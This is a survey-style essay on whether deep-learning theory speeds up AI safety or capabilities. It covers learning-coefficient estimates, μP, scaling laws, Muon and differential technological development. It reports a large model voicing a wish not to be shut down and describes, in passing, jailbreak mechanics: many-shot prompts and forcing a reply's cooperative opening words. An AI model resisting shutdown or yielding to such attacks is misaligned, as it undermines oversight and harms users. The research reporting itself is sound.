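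### Measuring how tightly the data pin down a model

Safety funders have paid for singular learning theory partly because it offers something to measure. Lau, Furman and colleagues (2023), in *The Local Learning Coefficient*, proposed $\lambda$, the measure of complexity in the free-energy formula, as a practical tool for neural networks. Nobody can calculate it exactly for a large network, so researchers estimate it:

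1. They take the trained network and record its loss, $L^*$.
2. They nudge the weights at random many times, while pulling them back toward low loss and toward where they started.
3. They average the loss over all the nudged copies to get $\bar{L}$.
4. They multiply the increase by $n\beta$, a number that sets how strongly the second step penalizes loss.

$$\hat{\lambda} = n\beta\,(\bar{L} - L^*)$$

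In the cow classifier with $n\beta = 100$, the nudged copies have an average loss of 0.005, because they can move freely along the line $a + 3b = 1$ but not away from it. The estimate is 100 × 0.005 = 0.5, which matches the exact value. If the data determined both weights, the average loss would be 0.01 and the estimate would be 1.

In small transformers, changes in this estimate mark stages of learning. Researchers hope developers could use it to detect a dangerous change inside a large model. Ji, Wang and Sun (2026), in *Bridging Singular Learning Theory and Mechanistic Interpretability at the Billion-Parameter Scale*, ran the most demanding test so far, on a public language model with a billion parameters and 154 copies saved during training. They switched off components to find which of the model's 144 help it close brackets, then checked whether the geometry matched these results.

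In the finished model, the ranking of components by estimated $\lambda$ partly matched the ranking by damage. The correlation between the two rankings was 0.64 on artificial strings of brackets, but only 0.16 on brackets in natural text.

Two other findings are discouraging for anyone who wants an alarm. First, the usual way of nudging a model this size moved the weights by several times their own magnitude, which changed the model's predictions, so earlier estimates for large models may not describe the trained model at all. Second, when Ji and colleagues kept the nudges small enough, ordinary curvature accounted for nearly all of the estimate, and the correction beyond it was typically 0.03 percent.

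The third finding matters most for monitoring. Ji and colleagues compared changes in each component's importance during training with changes in a version of the estimate that counts how many directions the data constrain. The typical correlation was 0.47 for components outside the bracket circuit but 0.09 for those inside it. The circuit's components became more important because their effect grew along directions that the data already constrained, so the count barely changed. A simpler measure, the effect of slightly scaling a component's output, had a correlation of 0.97. A high correlation is unsurprising, since slightly turning a component down is a mild version of switching it off. But the measure takes little compute and doesn't require singular learning theory.

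This result comes from one model and one task, and other researchers have applied the same family of methods to language models with up to 6.9 billion parameters. Still, a developer relying on the count as a warning would have largely missed the growth of the mechanism the researchers were watching.

### From measuring a model to choosing its data

A susceptibility links one part of a network to one piece of text. Baker, Wang and colleagues (2025), in *Structural Inference*, calculate it for attention heads, the parts of a transformer that pull in information from earlier words. They freeze the rest of the network and nudge one head's weights many times. For each nudge they record the loss on text in general, $L$, and the loss on one particular word in its context, $\ell$. Then they calculate how the two vary together:

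$$\chi = -\text{Cov}(L,\ \ell - L)$$

$\chi$ is negative when the nudges that hurt the network overall hurt its prediction of this word even more. In that case, the head probably helps to predict the word. A positive value suggests that the head makes the word less likely. According to the theory, $\chi$ also estimates how the head's freedom to move would change if the training data contained slightly more of that text.

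Baker and colleagues tested susceptibilities on a transformer with 3 million parameters. The method identified a group of attention heads that continue repeated phrases. Other researchers had already found that group in other ways, so the result was a check on the method.

The second meaning is more promising because a developer can use it in reverse, starting with a desired change in the model and calculating the change in the data that should produce it. *Patterning* applies this idea to the same small model. Giving certain words more weight made the repeated-phrase circuit form sooner, and giving them less weight delayed or prevented it.

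The researchers also trained transformers to recognize properly nested brackets. A network could get every training example right by checking the nesting, or just by checking that there were as many opening brackets as closing ones. The training data contained no sequences like ")(", which would distinguish the two rules. Changing the weight of examples that both rules got right changed how many of the networks learned each rule.

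This is probably the best result in the theory's favor. The fixes for the coin game needed levels with the coin in an unusual place, but here the researchers used the theory to find a change to the data without any such example. The method is demanding, however, because calculating the weights meant measuring how each example affected both solutions. The researchers therefore had to know about the unwanted rule and have networks that followed each solution.

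*Patterning in Practice* (2026) brings the method much closer to real alignment work by applying susceptibilities to a reward model, which scores a chatbot's answers during training and so shapes what the chatbot learns. Reward models often prefer long answers regardless of quality. The method estimates how each training example contributes to a bias like this, reweights the examples and retrains the reward model.

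Length bias is fairly easy to correct, though. *One Bias After Another* (2026) lists it among the biases that researchers can treat with a linear probe, a simple detector for a property in the model's internal signals, which requires no theory of learning. Probes did not work for sycophancy, the tendency to tell users what they want to hear. If reweighting the data reliably removed it, that would be good evidence that the theory adds something.

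### Tracing behavior to training examples

Data attribution means finding which training examples caused a given behavior. The classic method, influence functions, uses calculus to estimate how a model's output would change if one training example counted slightly more. In 2023, Roger Grosse and colleagues at Anthropic applied it to language models with up to 52 billion parameters. For a response from the largest model that expressed a desire not to be shut down, the most influential training passages included ones about survival and about AIs with humanlike emotions.

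That's the largest model in any of these tests, and the results are directly relevant to alignment. But they are explanations after the fact, and Simon and colleagues list data attribution among theory's practical benefits rather than under safety.

Attributing a behavior to single training examples works better when a few unusual examples cause it than when the whole dataset does. The cow classifier learned to rely on grass from all its training photographs together, but removing any one of them leaves its weights unchanged, so the influence of each photograph is zero.

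Research on training data has been less ambitious but has had more practical effect. Language models sometimes repeat passages from their training data word for word, including private information. Experimenters found that repetition in the data is a major cause, and that models trained on data without duplicates leak less. According to Gan and colleagues, removing duplicates is now standard practice. Developers also have a commercial reason to do it, since it makes training more efficient.

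### Limits on alignment by fine-tuning

Theorists have also studied what fine-tuning can't do. Yotam Wolf and colleagues proved in 2023, under some assumptions, that if fine-tuning makes a bad behavior rare without eliminating it, some prompts bring it back, and longer prompts can do so more reliably.

Suppose a chatbot acts like a mixture of two characters, a helpful one and a villain, and the villain starts with odds of one in a million. Each sentence in a prompt that fits the villain four times as well as the helpful character multiplies those odds by four. Ten such sentences multiply them by about 1.05 million, so the villain becomes slightly more likely than not. If fine-tuning made the villain a thousand times rarer, an attacker would need only five more sentences.

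Real chatbots do fail in roughly this way. In 2024, Anthropic researchers filled long prompts with examples of an assistant giving harmful answers, and found that adding more examples made the attack more effective on several companies' models. The theorem is right about the trend, but developers can't use it to calculate how long a prompt a particular model can withstand.

Also in 2024, Xiangyu Qi and colleagues found that safety training is shallow in one sense. They compared models of about 7 billion parameters before and after safety training, and the difference was concentrated in the first few words of a reply. If an attacker can make the reply begin with a few cooperative words, the model tends to go on to answer the harmful request. The researchers added training examples in which a reply starts out harmful and then turns into a refusal, and this made the models harder to attack.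 The finding was mainly experimental, but it explains what training changes inside a model and led to a better method, which is what safety funders hope to get from theory.

Theory has done less well with emergent misalignment, in which training on insecure code makes a model broadly malicious. Soligo and colleagues have since reported that the broadly malicious solution reaches a lower loss than a narrow one and is more robust to small changes in the weights, which resembles singular learning theory's account. But they had to train both kinds of model to compare them, so their work explains the result without predicting it in advance.

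### What would count as a success?

| Contribution | Largest models in the tests above | Known use in deployed systems |
|---|---|---|
| Local learning coefficient, checked against known components | 1 billion parameters | None |
| Choosing data by susceptibility to change a known circuit | 3 million parameters | None |
| Influence functions | 52 billion parameters | None |
| Finding that safety training is shallow | About 7 billion parameters | None |
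| Toy models of superposition | Very small networks | Sparse autoencoders, at one or more leading companies |
| Research on duplicates and memorization | Language models of various sizes | Standard practice |

"None" means no publicly known use, and companies may well do more in private. Neither of the two contributions in regular use depends on a difficult theorem about training.

A clear success would be for theorists to predict, before training, how a large model will behave in new situations, and to do so more accurately than an experienced engineer could guess. Emergent misalignment would make a good test. An independent group could assemble 20 narrow datasets, and theorists could predict which ones will make a particular large model misaligned. Someone tossing a coin would get 17 or more right only about once in 800 attempts.

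The theorists should also have to predict misalignment better than a developer who fine-tunes a small model on each dataset and looks at the results. The developer's method is a serious competitor because it takes little compute, but the theorists can do better, since small models don't always show the misalignment that larger ones develop.

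## Has learning theory made AI systems more capable?

Learning theory has made large models somewhat cheaper to train, mainly because developers can use it to work out how to set up a large training run from the results of small ones. Cheaper training counts as a gain in capabilities, but the largest measured improvements of the past decade came from experiments, mostly at companies.

### Tuning a small model to train a large one

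Before training starts, a developer has to choose a learning rate, the step size $\eta$ in the update rule. If it's too small, training wastes computing power, and if it's too large, the loss blows up. Someone training a small model can simply try many values. Someone spending tens of millions of dollars on one run has to experiment on smaller models instead, and the best learning rate for a narrow network is normally wrong for a wide one. (Width is the number of neurons in a layer.)

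The reason is easiest to see with Adam, the optimizer behind most large language models. Adam divides each parameter's step by the typical size of its recent gradients, so every weight moves by roughly $\eta$ per step, however large or small its gradient is. (In the cow classifier, $a$ and $b$ would move equally far and end at 0.25 each. A cow on a beach would still come out as a camel.)

Now take a neuron that adds up $d$ signals from the previous layer, each multiplied by a weight, and suppose each signal has a size of about 1. The initial weights are random, so their contributions mostly cancel, and developers scale them to keep the sum near 1 at any width. The *changes* in the weights don't cancel, because training pushes all of them in the direction that moves the neuron's output the desired way. One step therefore changes the output by about

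$$\Delta \approx d \cdot \eta$$

At width 256, a learning rate of 0.0032 changes the output by about 0.8. At width 8,192, the same learning rate changes it by about 26, which swamps the original signal. Dividing the learning rate by 32, to 0.0001, brings the change back to 0.8.

Dividing the learning rate by 32 everywhere would make the embeddings, which turn each word into a list of numbers, learn 32 times too slowly, because they already change at the same speed at any width. Greg Yang and Edward Hu solved this with separate rules for different kinds of layer, called the maximal update parametrization, or μP. When a model trained with Adam gets wider, the learning rate of the hidden layers falls in proportion, the rate for the embeddings stays the same, and the output layer starts with smaller weights. A developer can then find the best base learning rate on a narrow model and reuse it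 on a wide one.

Yang first worked out, in several papers of the Tensor Programs series, what happens to networks as their width approaches infinity. μP is the setup in which every layer learns as fast as it can without making training unstable. The practical method that followed is the best-known practical result in learning theory, and it came from company-funded work. Yang, Hu and colleagues at Microsoft and OpenAI presented it in *Tensor Programs V* (2022), which describes it as the first major practical benefit of the earlier theory.

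The compute savings in that paper were large for the time. The researchers tried 256 combinations of settings on a model with 13 million parameters and transferred the best one to BERT-large, a language model with 350 million. The whole search used about as much compute as training BERT-large once, and the result beat a well-tuned baseline. When they copied settings without μP, training failed. They also tuned a 6.7-billion-parameter version of GPT-3 using a model 168 times smaller, which took 7 percent as much compute as the full training run. The tuned GPT-3 did better overall than OpenAI's published model of the same size and about as well as one twice as large.

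The GPT-3 comparison has flaws, which the paper reports. The new model used a different form of attention from the published one, and the researchers' rerun of the old settings used the wrong form. They also trained the new model at higher numerical precision after its training kept diverging. Some of the improvement may therefore not be due to μP.

### Do developers still need μP?

Published work still uses μP in much the same way. *Predicting Training Re-evaluation Curves Enables Effective Data Curriculums for LLMs* (2025) describes tuning a 39-million-parameter model of width 256, which gave a base learning rate of 0.0162. For each larger model, the researchers multiplied this rate by 256 and divided by the new width, so a model of width 2,048 would get about 0.002. *Scaling Diffusion Transformers Efficiently via μP* (2025) extends the rules to image generators, and *Complete-muE* (2026)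 extends them to mixture-of-experts models, which use only part of the network for each word. *Learning Rate Transfer for Hybrid Transformer-SSM Architectures* (2026) mentions tests on ordinary transformers with up to 10 billion parameters, which is small by commercial standards.

The original theory covered width but not depth. In a transformer, each layer adds to a running signal, and theorists disagreed about how to scale those additions as the number of layers grows. Yang and colleagues argued that no rule in the family they studied would let developers reuse a learning rate across depths. Blake Bordelon, Cengiz Pehlevan and a colleague at Harvard analyzed the limit of infinite depth and found that models learn better if each addition is divided by the number of layers.

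Dey, Zhang and colleagues (2025), in *Don't be lazy*, tested both approaches and found that the Harvard rule kept the best learning rate the same from 2 layers to 128. The full method, which they called CompleteP, needed 11.8 percent less computing power than μP to reach the same loss in models with 1.9 billion parameters. The saving was 34.4 percent in a very narrow model with 179 layers, but few developers would choose that shape.

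CompleteP is a clear case of public grants for theory leading to cheaper training. The chip company Cerebras supplied the computers and several of the researchers. The academic authors, including Bordelon and Pehlevan, credit DARPA, private foundations and four NSF grants, three of them from the mathematics division that also ran MoDL. None of this money was labeled as capabilities funding.

There is also newer evidence against μP. Zhou, Xing and colleagues (2026), in *How to Set the Learning Rate for Large-Scale Pre-training?*, compared it with a formula that they fitted to experiments on models with up to 3 billion parameters:

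$$\eta^* = 38.5 \cdot N^{-0.22} \cdot D^{-0.35}$$

Here $N$ is the number of parameters and $D$ is the amount of training data. The best learning rate falls by 40 percent when the number of parameters grows tenfold, and by 55 percent when the amount of data does. The original μP theory had no rule for the amount of data, but Zhou and colleagues used an extended version that has one.

They then trained mixture-of-experts models with 4 and 12 billion parameters, once with each method, and the fitted formula did better at both sizes. After a final stage of training, the smaller model answered 43.5 percent of questions correctly with the fitted formula and 42.2 percent with μP on a standard English multiple-choice test, where guessing gives 25 percent. The gap was a little larger on a Chinese test.

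Zhou and colleagues explain this by saying that engineers have already removed much of the problem. Many recent models include QK-Norm, a component that keeps the signals inside the attention mechanism at a steady size. With it, those signals no longer grew out of control as the network got wider, even without μP. When Zhou and colleagues left its effect out of the calculation, the instability came back. They tested only one type of architecture, but many large models now use it.

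Chan is skeptical for other reasons. In *Quick Paper Review*, Chan reports from conversations with deep learning engineers that academic theories of this kind haven't been useful for large language models. Chan doesn't say how many engineers there were or where they worked, and at least some OpenAI staff thought μP was worth testing on a version of GPT-3. Chan also says that a simple model is enough to derive much of μP, which is easier to check. *Tensor Programs V* uses a linear network with one hidden layer to explain the main effect, and the single-neuron calculation above took a few lines. But a short derivation is easier to find once somebody knows the answer.

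### Scaling laws came from measurements

Scaling laws have probably influenced spending on AI more than any other formula. The version that developers use to plan a training run is

$$L(N, D) = E + \frac{A}{N^{\alpha}} + \frac{B}{D^{\beta}}$$

$N$ is again the number of parameters, $D$ is the amount of training data in tokens (words or pieces of words), and $E$ is the floor for the loss $L$. Researchers estimate the other four constants from experiments. Training takes about $6ND$ arithmetic operations, so a developer with a fixed budget has to choose between a bigger model and more data.

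Theorists had derived laws of this general shape long before, but for simple learners and with the wrong exponents. In 2017, Joel Hestness and colleagues at Baidu, the Chinese internet company, measured how error falls with more data. They found exponents between 0.07 and 0.35, where theory had suggested 0.5 or 1. Halving the error takes four times as much data with an exponent of 0.5 and about 20,000 times as much with an exponent of 0.07.

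In 2020 Jared Kaplan and colleagues at OpenAI measured scaling laws for language models and concluded that developers should use most of any extra computing power to make models larger. With ten times as much computing power, developers should use about 5.5 times as many parameters but only 1.8 times as much data. GPT-3, released that year, had 175 billion parameters and trained on just 300 billion tokens.

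In 2022, Jordan Hoffmann and colleagues at DeepMind re-estimated how to divide computing power between model size and training data. They found that the two should grow equally, by about 3.2 times each for a tenfold increase in computing power. They tested this with Chinchilla, a model with 70 billion parameters trained on 1.4 trillion tokens. It beat DeepMind's earlier Gopher, which had four times as many parameters but used about the same amount of computing power. Developers have since trained models on far more data per parameter.

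Better measurement corrected the mistake. *On the Origin of Algorithmic Progress in AI* (Gundlach, Fogelson and colleagues, 2025) reports that later researchers traced Kaplan's result to small models, uncounted parameters, and a fixed warm-up period at the start of training. No theory of deep learning had predicted the right balance.

Yasaman Bahri, Kaplan and colleagues published a theory of where the scaling exponents come from only afterwards, in 2024, and researchers were still working on the question in *On the origin of neural scaling laws* (2026). That paper also hints that theory could matter more later. In transformers with two or four layers, one of the fitted exponents was about 0.5 with μP and 0.35 without it. If large models showed the same difference, the benefit of μP would grow with scale, but nobody has shown that yet.

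### Optimizers that began as mathematics

Adam is partly a product of theory. In 2011 John Duchi, whose team now has an Alignment Project grant, and two colleagues derived a method that gives each parameter its own step size. They started from a mathematical theory of making predictions one example at a time. Adam, introduced in 2014, uses an adapted version of their idea and came with a proof that it would reach a good solution on simple problems. Four years later, researchers at Google found an error in the proof and identified simple problems on which Adam never settles on the best answer, but developers kept using it because it worked.

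The best-known recent optimizer is Muon, which Keller Jordan and collaborators released in 2024. The weights of a layer form a table of numbers, a matrix, and so does their gradient. Adam adjusts each number in the table separately. Muon breaks the whole gradient into independent directions and gives each of them the same strength:

$$G = U \Sigma V^{\top} \quad \longrightarrow \quad U V^{\top}$$

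$\Sigma$ contains the gradient's strength in each direction. If the strength is 10 in one direction and 0.1 in another, an ordinary gradient step is 100 times larger in the first. Muon's step is equally large in both, so the network learns the weaker pattern sooner.

Jeremy Bernstein and Laker Newhouse at MIT had derived steps of this form from theory, by asking which change lowers the loss fastest without altering a layer's output by more than a set amount. They also suggested a fast way to compute these steps. Jordan then refined the method and made it practical through repeated timed attempts to train a small language model as quickly as possible.

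Estimates of Muon's benefit vary. In early 2025 the Chinese company Moonshot AI reported that Muon needed about half as much computing power as AdamW, the usual version of Adam, and it later used a variant of Muon to train a model with a trillion parameters. A poorly tuned baseline can easily make a new optimizer look better than it is. When Kaiyue Wen and colleagues at Stanford carefully tuned both sides of the comparison later in 2025, they found a much smaller benefit. Muon and similar optimizers were 1.4 times as fast as AdamW for models with 100 million parameters, but only 1.1 times as fast for models with 1.2 billion.

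The National Science Foundation now funds theory in this area. Its CAREER grant to Zhiyuan Li at the Toyota Technological Institute at Chicago provides $349,963 for a theory of optimizers suited to particular architectures, including methods that, like Muon, measure distance in unusual ways. The main justification in the abstract is that training takes too much time, energy and money, and the planned work includes tests on training systems relevant to industry. Li also plans to study how the optimizer affects a model's performance under distribution shift, which would fit a funding call for safety research.

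### How much of AI's progress came from theory?

Researchers usually divide progress in AI into more computing power, better algorithms and better data. The computing power used to train the largest models has grown about fivefold a year, according to the *International AI Safety Report 2026* (2026). The report also cites an estimate that better algorithms reduce the computing power needed for a given result by a factor of 2 to 6 each year. *A Rosetta Stone for AI Benchmarks* (2025) estimates a factor of 4 to 8, depending on the models and the method. The best guess in Epoch AI's *The least understood driver of AI progress* is about 10, with a range from 2 to 50.

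Researchers mostly make these estimates by measuring how much models improved, subtracting what extra computing power explains, and calling the rest algorithmic or software progress. The estimates therefore can't show how much of that progress came from theorems, lucky guesses, or better datasets.

Gundlach and colleagues tried to identify the individual improvements by training small models with and without various innovations, then extrapolating to the computing budgets of 2023. They started from the LSTM, an older architecture that reads text one word at a time. Because the gains multiply, the shares below are of the logarithm of the total gain.

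| Change, 2012–2023 | Gain in efficiency | Share of the total | Where it came from |
|---|---|---|---|
| From LSTMs to transformers | 352× | 72% | Mostly experiments at Google |
| From Kaplan's balance of size and data to Hoffmann's | 3.7× | 16% | Measurements at DeepMind |
| Everything else in the estimate | 2.6× | 12% | Mixed |
| **Total** | **about 3,360×** | **100%** | |

The last category includes optimizers, normalization, activation functions and mixture-of-experts models. If all the gains in this category came from theory, which they surely didn't, theory would have made training about 9 percent more efficient per year, compared with a total improvement of a factor of 2.1 per year.

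The extrapolation is long, since the transformers in these experiments had at most 29 million parameters. Epoch AI criticizes an earlier version for this but still finds plausible the main idea that a few innovations account for most of the gains and are worth more at larger scales. *The Economics of Recursive Self-Improvement* (2026) also accepts that algorithmic progress has mostly favored large scales.

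A bigger problem with using these figures to judge theory is that Gundlach and colleagues tuned the learning rate for every family of models they compared. That was sensible for their purposes, but it removed the mistake that μP prevents, so the figures would show almost no benefit from μP even if it had saved developers a lot of money.

Data may matter more than any of this. In *Pretraining progress is mostly data* (2026), Patel and Han combined public model designs from 2019 to 2025 with public datasets from the same years. Better data made training 12 times as efficient, while better designs, including optimizers and initial weights, made it 3.7 times as efficient. Much of the improvement in data came from bigger collections and better filters, and researchers can develop filters by training models on different selections of data and comparing the results. Patel and Han used small models,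 and they warn that design changes may have helped mostly by keeping very large training runs stable, a benefit their experiment doesn't measure. The experiment also leaves out reinforcement learning, which has driven much of the progress of the past two years.

*The Role of Rigor in Artificial Intelligence* (2026) argues that developers have managed with so little theory because they can score nearly every new idea on the same measures they want to improve, and keep whatever scores best. For example, a developer can test an optimizer in an afternoon and decide whether to use it without knowing why it works.

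Public grants have probably done more than theory to make AI systems more capable. The attention mechanism central to the transformer came from experiments that Dzmitry Bahdanau, Kyunghyun Cho and Yoshua Bengio ran in 2014, with Canadian public funding, to improve machine translation. A funder worried about side effects on capabilities would therefore have had more reason to worry about that project than about most theorems.

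The best example of theory improving capabilities is the older work that led to the LSTM, a type of neural network. Gundlach and colleagues' estimate leaves this work out because it uses the LSTM as its starting point. In 1991 Sepp Hochreiter, a student in Munich, analyzed why networks of the time couldn't learn from events far back in a sequence. The learning signal was multiplied by some factor at every step back, and if that factor is 0.9, less than 0.003 percent of the signal is left after 100 steps. Hochreiter and Jürgen Schmidhuber designed the LSTM to keep the factor at 1, and it became a leading method for speech recognition and translation.

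### Does theory mainly accelerate capabilities?

If computing power grows fivefold a year, developers would get the same gain as an 11.8 percent saving in computation by waiting about four weeks.

| Result | Low estimate | High estimate |
|---|---|---|
| μP | 1.0× | 2.0× |
| CompleteP | 1.13× | 1.13× |
| Muon | 1.1× | 2.0× |
| **All three multiplied** | **1.25×** | **4.5×** |
| **Equivalent growth in computing power** | **7 weeks** | **11 months** |

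The low figure for μP reflects Zhou and colleagues' finding that a fitted formula does at least as well. The high figure assumes that μP alone explains the GPT-3 comparison, in which a model performed like one twice its size. Even the low total is probably a little too high, because it attributes all of Muon's gain to theory. Improvements also tend to overlap. When Gundlach and colleagues combined several, they got a gain of 7.9 times rather than the 21.7 times expected from multiplying the separate gains.

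A few weeks can still be worth a lot of money. On a $100 million training run, CompleteP would save $11.8 million, more than NSF planned to spend on a round of MFAI.

The claim that theory "mainly accelerates capabilities" implies that theory helps capabilities more than safety, and that AI progress would be noticeably slower without it. The first is probably true of the published results so far, since developers have used μP and Muon to train large models, while hardly any difficult theorem about training has led to a safety method in regular use. The evidence for the second is much weaker. The published gains amount to somewhere between weeks and months of progress over several years, and part of that came from companies' own researchers.

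Companies may have gained more from theory than their publications show. Theory grants also train people whom AI companies hire, and none of these estimates includes what those people build there. The largest risk is probably a future result that improves the exponent in a scaling law, because its value would keep growing as companies spend more on computing power. A funder could reasonably treat a proposal to improve that exponent differently from a proposal to explain why a network relies on grass to recognize a cow.

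## When does research that helps both sides still favour safety?

A grant can speed up capabilities and still be good for safety, provided it speeds up safety work by more. The philosopher Nick Bostrom introduced this idea in 2002 as *differential technological development*. He doubted that anyone could fully ban a technology with large commercial potential, but thought people could affect how fast technologies arrive and perhaps in what order. His aim, as quoted in *Notes on Differential Technological Development* (Nielsen, 2024), was to slow dangerous technologies and accelerate beneficial ones, especially those that "ameliorate the hazards posed by other technologies".

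Sandbrink, Hobbs and colleagues apply the idea to research funding in *Risk-sensitive innovation* (2024). An earlier version, *Differential technology development* (2022), used a name closer to Bostrom's. They draw on climate policy, where low-emission technologies reduce the harm from older ones. A funder can similarly favor technologies that defend against a dangerous one, make it safer or replace it, but only if the funder can foresee what a technology will do and change when it arrives. They think this is sometimes possible.

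Foreseeing the effects is harder. In 2002 Bostrom counted superintelligence among the technologies worth promoting, because it could help people deal with the dangers of nanotechnology. Nielsen suspects that few people would classify it that way today, and asks whether the category is clear enough to guide funding. A missile shield, for example, may make a country more willing to strike first, even though it looks defensive.

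### A gap measured in months

To take a made-up example, suppose companies are developing AI agents that can work unsupervised for months, and the alignment work needed to use them safely will finish 6 months after the agents arrive. During those 6 months, companies would have agents they couldn't use safely.

Suppose safety work is on course to finish 6 months after capability work. Grant A funds a result that saves 4 months of safety work and 1 month of capability work, so the gap shrinks to 6 − 4 + 1 = 3 months. Grant B funds a result that saves 1 month of safety work and 3 months of capability work, so the gap grows to 6 − 1 + 3 = 8 months. Both grants speed up capabilities, but a funder that rejected every project with that side effect would lose the 3-month reduction from grant A.

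These figures assume that nobody would have found either result without the grant. A grant's counterfactual effect is the difference it makes compared with what would have happened without it. If there is an 80 percent chance that companies would have had grant B's capability gain anyway, the grant brings the agents forward by only 0.6 months on average. The expected gap is then 6 − 1 + 0.6 = 5.6 months, a small improvement. In general,

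$$\text{expected gap} = 6 - (1-q)\,s + (1-p)\,c$$

Here $s$ is the number of months of safety work saved, and $c$ is the number of months of capability work saved. The chance that the capability gain would have come anyway is $p$, and the chance that the safety gain would have come anyway is $q$.

| Grant | Chance of capability gain anyway ($p$) | Chance of safety gain anyway ($q$) | Expected gap in months |
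|---|---|---|---|
| None | – | – | 6.0 |
| A | 0% | 0% | 3.0 |
| B | 0% | 0% | 8.0 |
| B | 60% | 0% | 6.2 |
| B | 80% | 0% | 5.6 |
| B | 80% | 80% | 6.4 |

Grant B narrows the gap only if $p$ is above two thirds. The last row shows that the outcome also depends on whether companies would have found the whole result without the grant, including its use for safety. If they probably would have, the grant changes less, and the change is for the worse. With $p$ at 80 percent, the grant becomes harmful once $q$ passes 40 percent.

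So "companies would have found it anyway" is a good defence of grant B only if companies would have found the capability gain without the safety gain. For example, a company can choose a learning rate with a formula fitted to experiments, as Zhou and colleagues did, and save money without learning anything about which solutions training favours.

Grant B also carries a risk that the average doesn't show. Its expected gap of 5.6 months combines an 80 percent chance of a 5-month gap with a 20 percent chance of an 8-month gap. If society could cope with a gap of 6 months but not 8, the grant would create a 20 percent chance of disaster where there had been none.

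### Some months matter more than others

Nate Soares of the Machine Intelligence Research Institute objects to judging research by whether it advances alignment more than capabilities. In *A note about differential technological development*, he supposes that alignment needs 1,000 person-years of research. Of these, 900 divide into five-year pieces that researchers can work on in parallel. The other 100 consist of four pieces that each take 25 years, however many people work on them. If human-level AI is 26 years away, there is just enough time to finish. A project that completed all 900 person-years of the parallel work but brought human-level AI forward by two years would leave too little time for the 25-year pieces.

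In the gap model, grant A therefore helps only if it saves its 4 months on the slowest part of the alignment work. If it saves them on a part that would have been ready in time anyway, the alignment work finishes no earlier and the gap grows to 7 months.

The objection is weaker against learning theory than against most safety research. Soares thinks many people can study the behavior of current systems in parallel, while work that needs a new theoretical framework is slow and hard to divide. Saving a month on theory is therefore more likely to shorten the safety effort as a whole. One commenter asked whether building advanced AI might also involve some slow work. If so, research that sped up only the quick parts would hardly bring advanced AI closer. Another replied that Soares's model matters less if rough practical methods can align each generation of AI well enough, because developers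 could then use those systems to help align the next.

The gap model also treats danger as building up month by month. Li Gan's *Safety Research and the Allocation of Frontier Compute* (2026) adds the danger of the training itself, which comes with each gain in capability, however fast developers make it. This danger depends on how much alignment work is ready when developers train the stronger model.

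Gan, an economist, models a regulator that must decide how a company divides its computing power before anyone knows how well safety research works. In one of the main scenarios, this ignorance could raise the probability of catastrophe by up to 5.9 percentage points, compared with an informed choice among the same options. Finding out whether safety work also advances capabilities would eliminate that increase, but finding out whether safety work is weak would not reduce it at all. A regulator that knew about the side effect would assign more computing power to safety research, because the research would delay useful products less. The model is about computing power rather than grants for theorists, and its risk figures are assumptions, but it still gives funders a reason to spend some money on measuring side effects.

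### Can anyone sort the questions in advance?

Daniel Murfet, a mathematician who works on singular learning theory, thinks the theory might explain scaling laws and why certain abilities appear as models grow. Murfet acknowledges that this could help alignment, since it is hard to align models nobody understands, but could also show companies how to improve the exponents in scaling laws or get the same abilities from smaller models.

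Murfet's conclusion depends on how far companies can get without theory. If trial and error will stall before AI reaches human level, theory is probably harmful on balance, because it could help companies get past that point. If companies will reach human-level AI anyway, theory may be a risk worth taking. Murfet believes they already know enough to build it but not enough to align it, and concludes that "we have to take some risks".

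This is an argument that $p$ is high, and events have supported it so far, since capabilities have kept rising quickly with little help from theory. But $p$ can be high for most theory and still be low for the most dangerous result. Companies already have strong reasons to look for better scaling exponents, so if a theorist found a way to improve them that companies had missed, the improvement might well not have happened without the grant. A respondent to *Expert Survey* (2025), which asked specialists about research priorities, similarly worried that capability gains from research on predicting new abilities could offset its benefits for safety.

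Some mathematicians who study neural networks see little distinction between alignment and capabilities research when the work explains how networks function. They add that theorists have to follow their own sense of which questions are promising. If they are right, sorting projects into alignment and capabilities won't work, but projects can still differ in their effects. Grants A and B each help both sides, and one is much better than the other.

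Other researchers would fund only the questions about deep learning that matter most for alignment. Their examples include what training on human feedback changes inside a model, and whether anyone can predict deception before training starts. One such proposal describes the difference between Adam and plain gradient descent as only vaguely connected to alignment.

The cow classifier is a small counterexample, because the optimizer affects which solution training reaches. Plain gradient descent gave the background nine tenths of the output on the training photographs, while Adam would give it three quarters. The Alignment Project is paying Silverstein and Ganguli to study an optimizer for that reason. A project's topic is therefore a poor guide to whether it favours safety, and the possible uses of its results are a better one. For example, a theorem about which of two solutions Adam tends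 to reach is more useful for alignment than one about how quickly it reaches either.

### Keeping results private

Interpretability researchers have argued about whether to withhold some of their results. Marius Hobbhahn and Lawrence Chan recommend in *Should we publish mechanistic interpretability research?* that work that could greatly advance capabilities be shown first to a few trusted people and organizations, and that the rest be published widely. They note that most capability advances have come from trial and error and broad insights, and very few from studying the internals of particular networks. But they think this may only show that interpretability isn't very good yet, since better tools would probably help both safety and capabilities more.

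There are some early signs of that. *Interpretability Externalities Case Study* discusses H3, an alternative to the transformer whose designers drew on interpretability research into how transformers continue repeated patterns. The author doubts that H3 itself will speed up AI much, but concludes that most good interpretability research should stay unpublished. Christopher Potts of Stanford sees similar events as a success. In *Assessing skeptical views of interpretability research*, Potts credits the study of attention with "numerous fundamental improvements" and wants more research with a clear path from analysis to better models.

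Hobbhahn and Chan also collected other researchers' opinions. Soares would like a large interpretability community that shares results freely among its members but not with outsiders. Neel Nanda opposes secrecy and thinks that what researchers choose to study matters more than whether they publish it. Stephen Casper thinks that if work is too risky to publish, it is often better not to do it.

Public grants leave less room for secrecy. NSF requires researchers to put papers from its grants in a free public repository, and the ERC requires immediate open access to peer-reviewed papers. These rules apply only to papers that researchers choose to publish. The ERC's grant agreement also requires researchers to make their results public as soon as they can, with exceptions for reasons such as security. Even when the rules allow secrecy, young theorists need publications to get jobs, and an agency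 would struggle to justify spending taxpayers' money on results that only a select group may read.

Secrecy is also a problem because the companies that would misuse a result are often the ones that need it. A better way to choose training data makes models safer only if developers adopt it. Hiding the result from them would reduce both $c$ and $s$. For public funders, the realistic time to consider side effects is before they award the grant.

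### Safetywashing

Funders would find this easier if they could measure how closely safety and capabilities correlate. In *Safetywashing*, Ren, Basart and colleagues (2024) tried to do so for benchmarks, the standard tests developers use to compare models. They define safetywashing as passing off capability gains as progress on safety, and list the wish to please grantmakers among its causes.

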